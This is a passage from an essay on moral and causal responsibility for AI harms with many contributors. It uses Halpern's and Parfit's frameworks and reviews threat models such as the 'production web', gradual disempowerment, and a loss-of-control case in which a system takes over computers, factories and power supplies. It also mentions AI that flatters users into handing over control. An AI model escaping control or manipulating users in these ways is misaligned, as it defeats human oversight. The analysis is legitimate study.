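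Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, objects that the NESS test lacks a definition of "sufficient". In one example, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. The poisoned tea and Pamela's drinking it look sufficient for her death, so Claire seems to have caused it. Wright answers that the set of sufficient conditions must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. Halpern replies that the list of conditions then has no obvious end, since it might also have to include that Pamela had no natural immunity and that nobody gave her an antidote.

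Joseph Halpern's method, developed with Judea Pearl, starts with an explicit model that lists the relevant variables and has equations for how each depends on the others. This makes it easier to see where people disagree. In one of Wright's cases, one polluter discharges 15 units of waste and a second discharges 13, when 14 are enough to cause injury. If the model allows the first polluter to discharge only 15 units or none, the second polluter's waste never makes a difference, so it is not a cause. If the model also allows the first polluter to discharge 4 units, the second polluter's 13 would be decisive in that case, so its waste counts as a cause.

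AI companies can usually choose how large a model to train and how widely to release it, so they resemble polluters who can vary how much they discharge more than polluters who must discharge a fixed amount or nothing. On Halpern's approach, this makes it harder for a smaller company to argue that the leader's model was enough by itself and that its own contributed nothing. But the smaller company's lawyers could propose a different causal model of the facts, and the mathematics would not determine which one is right.

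### Measuring a share

Both tests give only a yes-or-no answer. Many people feel that a voter in an 11–0 election is less responsible for the result than a voter in a 6–5 election, and Chockler and Halpern proposed a number to express this difference. An actor's degree of responsibility is 0 if the actor is not a cause of the outcome. Otherwise it is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this actor alone.

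In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before any one supporter's vote became decisive. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In the 6–5 election, k is 0, and each of the six has a degree of 1.

The same calculation applies to the five companies. If any one model was enough to cause the disaster, the other four companies would have to hold back before the disaster depended on the fifth, so each company gets 1/5. If the disaster required three models, only two of the others would have to hold back, so each company gets 1/3.

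| Situation | Does each pass the but-for test? | Does each pass the NESS test? | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter for the winner, 6–5 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Voter for the winner, 11–0 | No | Yes | 1/6 |
| Five companies release, one model is enough | No | Yes | 1/5 |
| Five companies release, the disaster takes three | No | Yes | 1/3 |
| Four companies release, the disaster takes three | No | Yes | 1/2 |
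| Three companies release, the disaster takes three | Yes | Yes | 1 |

These degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1. They total 6 for the six voters in the close election and 5/3 for the five companies in the three-model disaster. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, since the number measures how close an actor came to being decisive.

If the degree of responsibility measured guilt, an accused company could reduce its guilt just by having more imitators. In a vote of 1,001 to 0, each voter's degree falls to 1/501. Similarly, if a sixth company joins five whose models were each sufficient to cause the disaster, everyone's degree falls from 1/5 to 1/6, although the first five acted no differently and the disaster is no smaller. Most people would not accept having imitators as a moral defence, although experiments by Keshmirian and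 colleagues suggest that people do punish each member of a group less than a lone offender.

The definition can also assign too much responsibility to small actors. In an example of Halpern's, one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls a single vote, and both back the winner. If the large voter could have split the votes between the candidates, the small voter's degree of responsibility is still 1/2. A tiny start-up that copied a frontier company's method could get a similarly high degree. Halpern concedes that the definition is naive and lists alternatives. One gives large actors more weight, but somebody has to choose the weights. Another halves the degree with each change required, which would give the companies 1/16 in the first disaster and 1/4 in the second. He cites experiments in which people seemed to judge responsibility roughly in line with the original formula, and a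 later argument that they also consider how many different ways the person could have been decisive.

American courts often ignore such fractions. Suppose Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same time, and either one alone would have broken it. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but under joint and several liability the owner can collect the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money. This protects the owner and leaves the wrongdoers to divide the loss between themselves.

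### What the actor believed

Degree of responsibility depends on what really happened, including facts that the actor could not have known. Chockler and Halpern define degree of blame as the actor's expected degree of responsibility, given what the actor believed before acting. They multiply the actor's degree of responsibility in each situation the actor thought possible by the probability the actor gave that situation, then add the results.

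Their simplest example is a firing squad of ten marksmen. One has live bullets and the others have blanks, but none of them knows who has the live bullets. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because before firing he thought he had a one in ten chance of being the killer.

A company deciding whether to release a model can be treated in the same way. Say that it expects all four rivals to release theirs. It thinks there is a probability of 1/2 that the models are harmless, 1/4 that any one of them is enough for a disaster, and 1/4 that a disaster takes three. Its degree of blame if disaster follows is

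(1/2 × 0) + (1/4 × 1/5) + (1/4 × 1/3) = 2/15, or about 0.13.

Now suppose that the company's own tests had ruled out the harmless possibility, but its managers never read the results. If we use the probabilities they should have had, 1/2 for each of the two dangerous situations, the degree of blame doubles to 4/15. Chockler and Halpern draw the same distinction with a doctor who prescribes a drug without checking the patient's blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is zero if we use what the doctor believed, but a lawyer for the family will argue that the court should use what the doctor should have believed.

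This second calculation matters for AI because developers disagree widely about the danger. Under the first calculation, a sincere optimist gets a low degree of blame, even if the optimism is careless. The formula also leaves out what the actor wanted and what else the actor could have done. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge this with the example of President Truman. He was clearly partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but whether he acted wrongly depends on the alternatives he had. Of the terms used to define a culprit, the formula covers contribution and knowledge but not control or excuse.

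### The harmless torturers

The formula also assumes that a redundant or tiny contribution matters, which philosophers have disputed for forty years. Much of the debate goes back to Parfit's (1984) chapter on "moral mathematics" in *Reasons and Persons*.

Parfit imagined a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns the switch on one victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't notice the effect of any single turn, but together the turns cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that the torturers were no longer doing wrong.

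Parfit offered two explanations of why each torturer still acts wrongly. The first is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer adds a tiny amount to the pain of a thousand people, and the total is large. The second is that each belongs to a group whose members together inflict great suffering, even if no member does any harm alone. In 1984 he recommended the second explanation, mainly because fewer people would dispute it. It also covered his version of the two gunmen, in which he argued that each acts wrongly because together they kill.

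To stop the group from including everybody, Parfit defined it as the smallest set of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. This definition works well when any one of the five AI models is enough to cause the disaster, because all five companies would have had to hold back to prevent it. It works less well when the disaster requires three models, because any three of the five companies could have prevented it by holding back, which gives ten different smallest groups. Parfit noticed the same difficulty in a case where five rescuers stood on a platform that needed the weight of only four.

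A few years later, Parfit changed his mind. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what a group does together. He argued that neither gunman had acted wrongly in the objective sense, because neither shot made the victim's life any shorter. By the objective sense, he meant what each ought to have done if he had known all the facts. But Parfit thought results should not matter at all to blame, so if each gunman meant to kill and did not know about the other, each is as guilty as a successful murderer.

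McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, gives reasons to doubt both of Parfit's original explanations. He assumes that each shock is just strong enough to feel, and imagines a thousand "Inflictors" who each give one such shock to a thousand different people, so that a million people each suffer a faint annoyance. Each Inflictor causes as much total pain as each harmless torturer, but almost nobody would call the Inflictors' acts as bad. So the total pain each torturer causes cannot explain why the torturers' acts are so wrong. McMahan also doubts that acting together matters. If insect bites caused the other 999 pains and a single torturer knowingly added the last shock, the torturer's act would be just as wrong.

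On McMahan's account, each torturer does serious wrong by knowingly adding to a very great harm that particular people suffer, wherever the rest of that harm comes from. If he is right, campaigners would have to show that a company knew it was adding to a grave danger, but not that AI companies conspired or formed a group. The account fits best where each contribution makes things slightly worse, as when every new release gives attackers somewhat better tools. Its implications are less clear when the harm was already complete without the extra contribution.

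### Small chances of a large difference

Many contributions that look useless have a small chance of being decisive. Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) opens with a factory owner whose poisonous waste kills a girl downstream. That case is easy for anyone who judges acts by their consequences, but cases with thousands of contributors are hard. The blog post *Consequentialism and individual impact* (2011) summarises Kagan's answer with the example of buying a chicken. Most purchases don't change how many chickens a shop orders, but perhaps one in every N triggers an order for N more. Each buyer therefore has a 1/N chance of causing N deaths, so the expected result is one dead chicken per purchase.

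Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, disputes this reply. As *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) explains in discussing his argument, supply chains have slack, and a buyer who knows this can be confident of being nowhere near a threshold. The buyer can then infer little about the effect of a particular purchase from the average effect. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, goes further and holds that some acts have no chance of making a difference.

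The dispute matters less where the harm would be enormous. In Parfit's example, a nuclear engineer may be able to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but not a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. If many reactors each have many parts that carry such a risk every day, one of those parts will fail fairly soon.

Nefsky herself thinks an act can help without making the difference. She uses another case of Parfit's, in which ten thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. One pint gives each man about a drop, but she thinks it can still be real progress towards relieving their thirst. *What is the point of helping?* (2020) replies that we may sometimes have a reason to act when we seem unable to make a difference, but it cannot be the reason Nefsky identifies.

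Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, also criticises the idea that taking part in a group effort is reason enough to act. If someone asks why they should give up their water when it will not help, telling them that they would be doing their part does not answer the question, because a useless act does not seem to be part of anything. If taking part only means showing solidarity, the person could keep the water and hold up a banner instead. On Nefsky's argument, campaigners who tell a company to leave the race simply because the race is wrong would also have to explain how leaving could help, for instance by making it easier for a second company to leave.

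### Many hands and responsibility voids

The examples so far have assumed that everyone knows who did what. In real organisations, this is often hardest to find out. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Ryan and colleagues summarise it as the difficulty, even in principle, of determining who is responsible when many people and groups contribute to a decision or outcome. Thompson later applied it to the banking crisis of 2007 and the Gulf oil spill of 2010. He noted that some people escape blame they deserve and others are blamed unfairly, and he proposed assigning oversight to separate bodies.

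Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. She, Cooper and colleagues later listed it as one of four barriers to holding anyone accountable for software. The others are treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. Machine learning adds more contributors. One organisation may collect the training data, another may write the software tools, and a third may deploy the finished system.

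A good investigation can reduce the problem of many hands, since emails and test records may show who decided what. But it cannot find a culprit if no individual is responsible for the outcome even when all the facts are known. Philosophers such as Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees call this a responsibility void. Some writers say "gap" instead, a word that others reserve for harms done by autonomous systems.

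Whether there is a responsibility void, with no one responsible for the outcome, depends on how responsibility is defined. Under a strict definition, an actor is responsible only if they could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) uses a definition of this general kind and describes three factories that each choose a lake to pollute. If they choose at the same time, without knowing one another's choices, this is probably the worst arrangement for holding any single factory responsible. If they choose in turn, some sequences leave exactly one factory responsible and others leave none.

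The three-model disaster shows why the order of decisions matters. Suppose that the five companies decide one after another, in public. The first two release, the next two hold back, and the fifth releases. The fifth could have prevented the disaster, so it is responsible and the others are not. Now suppose that all five release. The third company could not have prevented the disaster by holding back, because the last two might still have released. By the time the fourth company decides, three models are already out. No company could have stopped the disaster alone, so there is a responsibility void.

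*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that, for a yes-or-no decision in which everyone can see what the others have done, a procedure can guarantee that someone is responsible for the outcome only if it is an "elected dictatorship". In such a procedure, the participants' choices lead at some point to one person who makes the decision alone. The result no longer holds if there is a third option, because someone may then be able to block each particular outcome without being able to impose any. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that any procedure that rules out several people being responsible for the same outcome must also be an elected dictatorship.

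AI companies do not decide by any such procedure. No office makes the final decision on whether a dangerous model is released, so voids are always possible under the strict definition. But that definition is very demanding, because it holds a company responsible only if it had the power to stop everyone else. In the sequence where all five companies release, it holds nobody responsible, while Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each company a responsibility of 1/3.

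Looser definitions also have problems. *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) tries several measures and finds that some leave responsibility voids, while one that avoids them sometimes holds a group responsible whatever it does. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, no rule can assign full responsibility for outcomes in some groups made up of people and AI agents. This result no longer holds if responsibility only requires that the group as a whole brought the outcome about. That weaker requirement would suit a campaign that wants to blame an industry, but Parfit argued in a 1988 draft that groups do not make decisions over and above those of their members, so if every member is blameless, the group cannot deserve blame.

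### When the harm would have happened anyway

Campaigners can therefore make a modest claim that spreading the cause of a harm among many actors divides their responsibility or makes it hard to trace, but does not by itself remove it. Each of the five companies still passes the NESS test, has a degree of responsibility above zero, and may have to pay the full damages in court.

An opponent would say that none of this answers the moral question. Suppose that one model is enough for the disaster, and a company is certain that its four rivals will release theirs. Holding back would then save nobody and would cost the company a great deal. The NESS test shows only that the company's release was a cause, and the formula for blame gives 1/5 only because it assumes that redundant causes count. The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) defends this sort of conclusion, arguing that if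 everyone else is sure to bring about the harm, refusing to join in is pointless and the fault lies with them.

This is a serious argument for a company that really is certain, and Parfit's later view supports it, but such certainty is rare. Suppose the company thinks each of its four rivals has a 90 per cent chance of releasing, independently of the others, and that the disaster would kill a million people. If one model is enough to cause the disaster, the company's release makes the difference only if all four rivals hold back. The probability of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which still means an expected 100 deaths. If the disaster takes three models, the company's release makes the difference when exactly two rivals release. The probability of that is about 4.9 per cent, and the expected toll is about 48,600. In practice the rivals' decisions would not be independent,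 and if one company's restraint makes the others more likely to hold back, both expected tolls are higher.

The defence is also hard for all five companies to use, because it blames those who were determined to go ahead, and each company is one of the determined rivals that the other four point to. To avoid blame, a company would have to show that it would have stopped if the others had, for example by supporting a limit on all of them. Its earlier conduct matters too. Parfit noted that if the two gunmen had agreed beforehand to shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because the death was not yet certain then. A company that helped persuade its rivals that everyone would release is in a similar position.

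The objection defeats the campaigner's claim in one kind of case. A company has contributed to the disaster without being culpable for it if it had good reason to be certain of the outcome, would have suffered a real loss by holding back, had done nothing to make its rivals go ahead, and would have stopped if they had stopped too. A court might still make it pay damages.

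## Harms from many developers that no single one causes

In many of the catastrophe stories that AI researchers tell, the damage builds up from thousands of ordinary business decisions, so even what the harmful act was is unclear, unlike in the puzzle of the five companies. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort such stories by who is accountable. For any case in which AI harms a whole society, they ask up to five questions about whoever created the technology, and the answers give six types of harm.

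1. Diffusion of responsibility. No unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating the technology.
2. Bigger than expected. One group created it and expected no major effect on society. A social media company generates artificial hate speech to train its filters, and the collection leaks to people who want to use it.
3. Worse than expected. The creators expected a large effect but no serious danger. An email assistant learns from its users' approval, and it gets more approval by making them nervous about offending one another.
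4. Wilful indifference. The creators foresee harm, do not want it, and carry on for profit or influence. A company's staff complain that its product may be hurting users, but it never seems a convenient time to change a profitable strategy.
5. Criminal weaponisation. The creators intend harm and do not work for a state. Someone alters the software of delivery drones so that they carry explosives.
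6. State weaponisation. A government uses AI to do harm, in war or in policing.

Diffusion of responsibility leaves an accuser without an obvious defendant, and Critch and Russell conclude that there may then be no single party that is primarily to blame. In the other five types, a single group created the technology, so an accuser knows where to start. When a harm is bigger or worse than expected, the argument will be about what the creators should have known. Wilful indifference is the type that most resembles the conduct of the tobacco companies, and a company that shows it meets every condition for a culprit unless it has an excuse.

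Their questions are all about creators, so they are of limited use in assigning blame. The same explosion is classified as criminal weaponisation if the creator is taken to be the criminal who altered the drones, but as "bigger than expected" if the creator is taken to be the company that wrote the original software and did not expect such a use.

### Automated companies that trade with one another

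Critch and Russell's real example of diffuse responsibility is the "flash crash" of 2010. Share-trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. Even so, in 2015 American prosecutors charged an individual, the London trader Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the market on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing orders he meant to cancel, but how much he contributed to the crash is still in dispute.

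Their main fictional example, the "production web", takes longer and ends worse. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language and planning, and competing companies turn it into software that helps managers make decisions. Managers find that the software can do almost all of their work. Another company adapts it to do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years machines can do nearly any job more cheaply than people. Living standards rise, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous payments. A few companies insist on keeping human staff, but they can't match their rivals' prices and soon fail or automate.

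Automated companies prefer to deal with other automated companies, which respond faster. Firms in mining, construction, power, freight and manufacturing begin to supply one another in a loop that needs nothing from anyone outside it. Auditors can't find human-readable records, and board members can't tell whether their own companies still serve people. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the loop for their basic needs, and it keeps using up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen. In the best ending, governments shut it down, but decades of hardship and perhaps famine follow.

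Nobody in this story is fully to blame. The researchers who published the algorithm contributed, but they had no reason to foresee a closed loop of companies. The last firms to automate had more reason to worry, but by then they faced bankruptcy if they refused. Critch and Russell attribute the failure to people's inability to agree on when to slow down and by how much.

They compare the problem to lead in food. No diner can taste the lead in a single meal, but small doses add up to mental illness across a population, and countries prevent this by testing food. The equivalent for AI would be an institution that could see how computing is used worldwide and notice a harmful pattern that no company could see. In the story, nobody builds one in time. If anyone is at fault, it is probably the governments that failed to create one, and whether they are to blame depends on whether anyone had warned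 them.

### Looking behind the last step

Stories like the production web were easy to overlook because analysts used to divide AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories draw attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the system or the system that malfunctioned. They proposed a third, "structural" perspective, which concerns how a technology changes the pressures on people and how those pressures affect what people do with the technology.

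Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the European railway system before 1914. Because the timetables interlocked, generals had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one view, which historians still debate, this helped turn a crisis into a world war, although the trains worked as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the danger would have been much lower if one person had behaved differently. When the answer is no, they think it more useful to ask what made the situation so dangerous than what triggered the disaster.

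A harm can have a structural cause and still have a culprit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the case of a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 to show how commercial pressure creates danger. The car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that a car that braked too readily would compare badly with competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. But the engineers knew what the brake was for, and pressure at work is a weak excuse for a decision that contributed to a death.

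Campaigners should therefore be careful with the word "structural", which a company accused of carelessness might welcome. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that the word sounds as if no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. "Accident" can carry more blame, as it did with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for which people held Boeing responsible.

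### Collapse by accumulation

Most older stories about AI catastrophe have one cause, a superintelligent system with the wrong goal. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls such risks "decisive" because a single abrupt event ends or permanently cripples civilisation. She contrasts them with "accumulative" risks, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until something triggers an irreversible collapse.

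Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. People no longer trust official information, governments can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

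Whoever launched the cyberattack is plainly to blame, but only for part of the disaster. The same attack on a healthier society might have caused only a few terrible weeks. Over 15 years, employers, advertisers, political campaigns and security agencies, most of which had never heard of one another, had weakened society enough to make the attack fatal.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic supports her claim that disruption spreads fast, but it is weaker evidence that recovery would be impossible, since most economies recovered within a few years.

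Another objection is that nobody could keep track of so many small harms. She answers that separate bodies could each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for signs of a crash. Such monitoring would also affect blame, because once a public body has warned that a system is close to breaking, anyone who adds to the strain can no longer plead ignorance.

### Gradual disempowerment

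In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humans could lose control without any triggering event. Their premise is that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people. People visibly steer these systems by voting and shopping. A less visible safeguard is that governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. People would lose that safeguard if AI did this work instead.

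Companies replace staff with AI because their competitors do. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. When wages shrink, households have less to spend, and companies have less reason to produce what people want. Automation happens faster when people expect it, since few will train for a job they think will disappear.

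Governments would then depend increasingly on taxes from AI companies. States that depend on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens, because they need their citizens less. An automated police force would never refuse an order, and good enough surveillance might stop a protest before it began. Meanwhile, AI systems would produce more and more of the news, entertainment and companionship that shape what people believe. In the past, a destructive ideology could do only limited harm to its followers because it needed them alive, but an ideology spread by AI systems would not have that limit.

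Each of these changes makes the others harder to stop. Companies can use their wealth to lobby against limits on automation. If the state taxes the companies and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but decide very little. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can outbid them.

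This could happen without a plot by people or machines, even if every AI system were "aligned", which roughly means that it did what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for preventing it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), by Subramanyam Sahoo, describes the same process inside public offices, where human deliberation starts to look like an expensive delay and officials reasonably cut it.

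*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of harm as unintentional and caused by many agents, and places much of the remedy in how society adopts AI and supports people who lose their incomes. This is awkward for campaigns against frontier companies, because employers and governments would largely make the decisions that matter.

### Objections to the slow scenario

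The economist Tyler Cowen called the gradual disempowerment argument one of the smarter ones he had seen, but was "very far from convinced". In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he asked when humans had ever been in control, and said he saw no real argument that AI systems would collude against people, least of all Chinese systems with American ones. The collusion objection doesn't answer the argument, since Kulveit and colleagues say that no coordination is necessary. His question about control is harder to dismiss. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises the related worry that the whole argument depends on how well institutions serve people today, which Kulveit and colleagues may have misjudged.

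Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) raises a stronger objection to the idea that all humans could gradually lose power. Davidson accepts that most people could lose power as their work loses its value, but doubts that everyone would. He argues that shareholders would still receive profits and governments could tax AI systems' earnings. He also asks why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would not agree to stop if honest AI advisers warned them that they were about to lose control. He guesses that all humans losing power to aligned AI systems is about ten times less likely than either a small group seizing extreme power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also thinks a slow process would leave time to respond.

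On Davidson's account, culprits are much easier to find, because only a small group of people could have prevented the outcome. But he also makes the best case he can against his own view. He imagines about 20 frontier companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of firms adapting their models. In this scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them, and they adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control. Careful people use AI less, so they lose wealth and influence to less careful people. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, and it is also the one in which blame would be hardest to assign.

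Jan Kulveit had already answered critics who rely on one institution to rescue another. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, he compared this to a shell game, because the critics keep moving the problem to a different institution. Each reply sounds reasonable by itself, since states can regulate the economy, culture can influence states, and economic power can shape culture, but all three would be relying less on humans at the same time. Defenders of the scenario also doubt that the few dozen leaders have as much control as Davidson assumes. A head of state or chief executive often serves the institution more than he directs it, and British officials still collect taxes in the name of a king who has no say in how they spend them. But people did notice British kings losing their power, since one was beheaded and another driven out.

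The most sustained recent criticism of Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group is *Why do we need social singularity?* by Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences. He complains that both describe only the processes that make things worse, as if the public would not resist. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. Hollywood writers have gone on strike partly over AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but they expect AI-equipped security forces to prevent it. Jedlička thinks they give conflict too little attention, though he grants that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

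He adds that when a company lays off staff, whether AI really caused the layoffs matters less politically than whom the public holds responsible. If he is right, the public may blame someone for a harm with thousands of contributors long before anyone has worked out the causes, and could easily blame the wrong party. Stone's account of causal stories would also predict such early blame.

### The last chance to prevent the harm

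The catastrophe stories differ a good deal when one applies the five conditions for a culprit to each of them.

| | Criminal misuse | Loss of control of one company's system | War between racing states | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | A criminal alters delivery drones and bombs a crowd. | A system pursues its goal by taking over computers, then factories and power supplies. | AI can locate hidden missiles and submarines. In a crisis, a government that fears losing its weapons strikes first. | Companies and states replace people until people no longer influence them. |
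| Act | Clear: altering and launching the drones. | Clear: training the system and running it. | Clear: ordering the strike. | Millions of lawful decisions to buy or use AI. |
| Contribution | Direct. | Direct, though others' research helped. | Direct for the attacker. Both states helped to create the fear. | Tiny for most, larger for the leading companies and states. |
| Knowledge | Full. | Disputed. The general danger is well known, but perhaps not this failure. | Full as to the deaths, poor as to the enemy's plans. | The general danger is public. Nobody knows which step is one too many. |
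| Control | Full. | Full before the system escapes, little afterwards. | Real, but perhaps only minutes to decide. | Weak for a single firm, stronger for large states acting together. |
| Excuse | None. | Pressure from rivals, if that counts. | Fear of being disarmed. | Competition, for most of those involved. |
| Last identifiable body able to prevent it | The criminal, until take-off. Before that, the company that released easily altered software. | The company, before it gives the system access to outside computers. | The leader who orders the strike. Before that, both governments, by agreeing limits on tracking. | Leading governments together, while they still depend on their citizens. No date marks the end of that period. |

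In three of the four stories, an identifiable person or organisation could have prevented the harm at a fairly definite moment. Blame can still be hard to settle, especially after a loss of control, but it would be clear whom to question. Gradual disempowerment is the exception. The governments with the power to act are still identifiable, but they face no deadline, so they can always put off a decision for another year without that year making the difference.

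The last body able to prevent a harm is also not necessarily the one most to blame. A president with ten minutes to decide whether an attack is coming has less real choice than governments that spent the previous decade refusing to discuss submarine tracking. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's objection to focusing on the last causal step applies here, because a campaign that condemned only the president would leave the next crisis just as dangerous.

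### Young on responsibility without blame

In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young asked who is responsible for sweatshops, which are a harm of this kind. In one of her examples, the American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which passed the order to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor that used many small factories, which also sent work out to people's homes. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. A factory owner in such a chain can say, often truthfully, that higher wages would put him out of business, and his government can say that strict rules would drive the work to another poor country.

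Young calls this structural injustice. It exists when the combined actions of many people and institutions, mostly pursuing ordinary goals within accepted rules, put large groups under a constant threat of domination or deprivation while giving others power or plenty. The usual way of assigning responsibility, which she calls the liability model, is to find a culprit. She reserves it for bosses who beat workers, owners who break labour law and states that fail to enforce it. But punishing them doesn't change the system, and she expects two factories to open elsewhere for each one that closes.

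She therefore adds a "social connection model", under which everyone whose actions help to sustain an unjust process has a forward-looking duty to help change it, like the duty to clear mines under the landmine treaty. Finding one person guilty does not release the others. Under the model, normal practices that a court would take for granted are also open to question. People share the duty and can fulfil it only by acting together, since one shopper's boycott changes nothing. Even the victims share it, because they have the strongest interest in change and know most about the conditions.

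Young thought this approach would persuade people better than blame does, because those who feel accused become defensive and point at someone else, which is easy when others really are involved. Her argument is plausible, but she offers no test of it, and earlier campaigns give it less support. Nestlé and the tobacco companies were very defensive, but accusing them still helped to change the rules.

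Other philosophers doubt the basis of the duty. *Why the social connection model fails* argues that merely taking part is neither necessary nor sufficient for responsibility. It argues that most participants are responsible instead because they perpetuate the injustice, are morally at fault, benefit from it, have ties to the victims or can put it right. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that the model plays down the guilt of groups that are to blame, such as the American electorate that returned George W. Bush to office during the Iraq war.

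Both criticisms matter more for AI than for clothes. According to *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016), shoppers do nothing morally wrong when they buy a shirt. The same is largely true of someone who uses a chatbot at work or a small firm that automates its accounts. Frontier companies are in a different position because there are few of them, each knows what it is training, and in 2023 leading AI executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They resemble the famous brands at the top of Young's supply chain, except that they also make the product. They contribute heavily, they profit, and they are better able than most to change course, so their duty need not rest on participation alone.

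Young's definition also fits some of the AI stories better than others. It requires that some people gain power or wealth while others lose it, which describes Davidson's world of a few very powerful owners but not a world in which every human has lost control. And most of these stories describe harm that doesn't exist yet, whereas sweatshop workers were already suffering when Young wrote.

Forward-looking responsibility is useful to campaigners because they can invoke it before anyone has been harmed. Young held that the duty grows with an actor's power to influence the process, so frontier companies and the governments of the states where they operate bear the largest share. A company may reply that Young also said nobody can fulfil the duty alone, but it can still support a limit on every company. If it lobbies against such a limit, that is a specific act by an identifiable actor, and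 an accuser can judge it by the ordinary conditions for blame.

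## Does the AI race excuse the companies in it?

Several frontier companies now say they would welcome a common limit on how fast AI advances. Meanwhile they keep building, and they usually defend this by arguing that stopping would change nothing because someone else would build the same system. In full, this replacement argument has four steps.

1. If we stop, another company will build the system about as soon.
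2. Its version will be no safer than ours.
3. So our stopping would prevent no harm.
4. Nobody is culpable for harm that they could not have prevented.

Philosophers disagree about the last step, and the puzzle of the five companies suggested that it holds only in rare cases. Whether any real company is one of those cases depends mostly on facts about the industry.

The argument that someone else would build the technology anyway works best for junior staff. If an engineer resigns, the company can hire another within weeks and build much the same system. The argument is weaker for a chief executive whose rivals copy the company's products and raise money by promising to catch up with it.

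### What one company's exit would change

Suppose five developers each have a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, independently of one another. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.95⁵, or 77.4 per cent, so the total risk is 22.6 per cent. If one developer stops and nobody takes its place, the total risk falls to 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 per cent. For a disaster that would kill a million people, that is about 41,000 fewer expected deaths. But if an equally risky company takes its place at once, the developer has given up its business without reducing the total risk.

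The excuse therefore stands or falls with replacement, and replacement can be partial.

| What happens | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| All five carry on | 22.6% |
| One stops and nobody replaces it | 18.5% |
| One stops, with a three in four chance that an equally risky company replaces it | 21.6% |
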